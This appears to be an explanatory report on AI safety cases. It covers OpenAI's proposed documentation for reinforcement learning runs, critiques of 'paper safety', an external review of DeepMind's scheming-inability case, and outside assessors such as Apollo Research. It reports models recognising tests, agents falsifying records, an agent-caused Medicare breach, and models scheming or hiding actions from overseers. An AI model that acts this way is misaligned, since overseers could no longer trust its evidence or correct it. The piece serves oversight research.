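A safety case is more demanding than a renewal form. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The operator writes it, and someone with authority to refuse permission should review it. Britain formally introduced safety cases for nuclear power in 1965 and also requires them from offshore oil and gas operators. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) adapted the idea to advanced AI. A developer might argue, for example, that its system is totally unable to cause a catastrophe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) holds that developers should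 be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

On 28 September 2026, the day news broke that it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI proposed making a halt the default for part of its own work. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* states that developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This documentation can fall short of a full safety case, which remains only an "aspirational north star" because OpenAI doubts that anyone can yet make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

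The components below come from The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* and from a summary by thezvi.

| Part | What OpenAI recommends |
|---|---|
| Alignment in training | Check training data by hand and with AI agents; penalise attempts to exploit the tests; hide the model's written reasoning from automated graders |
| Measuring alignment | Run worst-case stress tests; track whether models recognise tests, with "blocking thresholds" |
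| Containment | Use partly trained models to attack the test environments and find gaps |
| Monitoring | Watch runs live; alert staff and pause a run automatically; store transcripts so that nobody can edit them |
| Operations | Invite dissent; require approval from the research lead, head of safety and chief scientist; be able to pause and undo training |
| Investigation | Find the root cause of each incident and publish the findings |

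The automatic pause goes further than OpenAI's August rule, which requires people to stop the run. The transcripts that nobody can edit would also help, because agents falsified parts of some records in July.

OpenAI's form of dissent, the "pre-mortem", is the component most relevant to unlisted failures. Staff imagine that the run has gone badly and explain how. This can bring out worries that a checklist would miss, particularly if junior staff can speak freely, but it is still limited to what the participants can imagine. A partly trained model used to attack the test environment has an advantage here, because it may find a route that no person considered.

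The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside the company or by customers. thezvi calls them a good list to aim for but worries about their "enumeration pattern", which seems to mean working through known risks one at a time. thezvi thinks that even if OpenAI did everything on the list, the result wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. thezvi would also count attempted misconduct as an incident, even when something prevents it.

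OpenAI was already doing something similar before it published the guidelines. While its largest training run was on hold in August, it used smaller runs to gather more evidence of alignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). This lets a developer gather evidence without starting the activity in question, though a small run may not reveal what a large one would do. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) stated that the company had introduced safety cases and that a model needs a safety review to move from research to internal use and from there to release.

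### Safety on paper

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the method. In established industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and keep revising it until they retire the system. AI researchers have mostly written about cases that a developer assembles when deciding whether to deploy a finished model. The argument in such a case tends to be that the model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not only because test flights succeeded.

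The main argument for AI safety cases is their record in other fields, and AI developers can't rely on that record if they leave out the methods that produced it. The likely result of leaving them out is what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision someone has already made.

OpenAI's guidelines partly address this criticism, since they apply during training and cover choices about how to train. But the guidelines treat reinforcement learning separately from deployment, and Feakins and colleagues warn against splitting a safety case by stage, because a decision at one stage affects the risks at the next. They also object to turning safety cases into fixed standards, and think a regulator should set the goal and let the developer argue for its own way of meeting it. This lets the developer, which has the most to gain, write the argument. It also makes a safety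 case a standard rather than a rule in the legal sense, so it is less certain and slower to apply, as a catch-all trigger is.

Their method still needs a list, because it starts with identifying hazards. The two hazards in their worked example are help with weapons of mass destruction and a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. They acknowledge that it isn't yet clear which hazards an AI developer should identify. After the developer has reduced each risk, someone must formally accept what remains, and nobody can do that for a risk that isn't in the document.

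### Where the problem goes

Letting approval lapse without evidence solves one problem, because a missed inspection then stops the trial, as it would under an entry criterion. If OpenAI's agents had needed approval every week, based on someone's review of their network records, OpenAI might well have found the Medicare breach in June.

Making approvals lapse without evidence doesn't help when the evidence misleads the people reviewing it. A model that recognises tests can produce a clean result for a safety case as easily as it can avoid setting off a trigger. Brazil's approval of OX513A shows the same weakness in a milder form. Oxitec needed permission to move from experimental releases to national ones, and the commission examined data from Brazil, Malaysia and the Cayman Islands before granting it. Nobody brought up the foreign DNA because the questions were about the inserted gene.

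An outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case shows how hard it can be to spot a faulty assumption. DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims, because it would need both situational awareness and the stealth of the most skilled humans. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) challenges the claim about stealth with two accidents that involved none. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

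The CrowdStrike example is the stronger of the two, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. Knight Capital lost less than $1 billion, the reviewers' own financial threshold for severe harm, a term DeepMind's case hadn't defined. Still, one good counterexample is enough to weaken the assumption. Finding it took six people about four months of combined work, which was possible only because DeepMind had published its argument.

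Safety engineers call a reason to doubt a case a "defeater", and some now want developers to publish theirs. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording why someone raised or dismissed each doubt, and the assumptions behind that decision, so that reviewers can reopen the question if circumstances change. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a worked case with a list of defeaters. One entry, rated high and unresolved, is that an AI may act faster than its overseers can respond. Another is that it may use strategies with no human equivalent. This second entry at least allows for an unlisted failure, though a monitor can't learn from it what to look for.

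The reviewers of DeepMind's case also want every safety case to explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it, because developers are trying to improve some of the abilities that the case says a model lacks. Such an explanation would in effect be a stop condition. A regulator that reverses the default therefore still has to draft triggers, and the operator's assumptions are a good source for them. DeepMind's case, for instance, could lapse the first time a model hid a consequential action from its overseers.

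Someone outside the company must also be able to check the evidence. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, whose assessments are meant to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will test four claims: that training didn't encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests don't provoke models to do so, that models haven't tried to during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. The last claim matters most, because if it is false, the absence of known attempts is little evidence that there were none.

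The assessors will not see everything. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of an AI safety research group. She complains that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Apollo's reports will list the questions it couldn't assess. If permission lapsed without evidence, each of those gaps would delay the next stage until somebody filled it.
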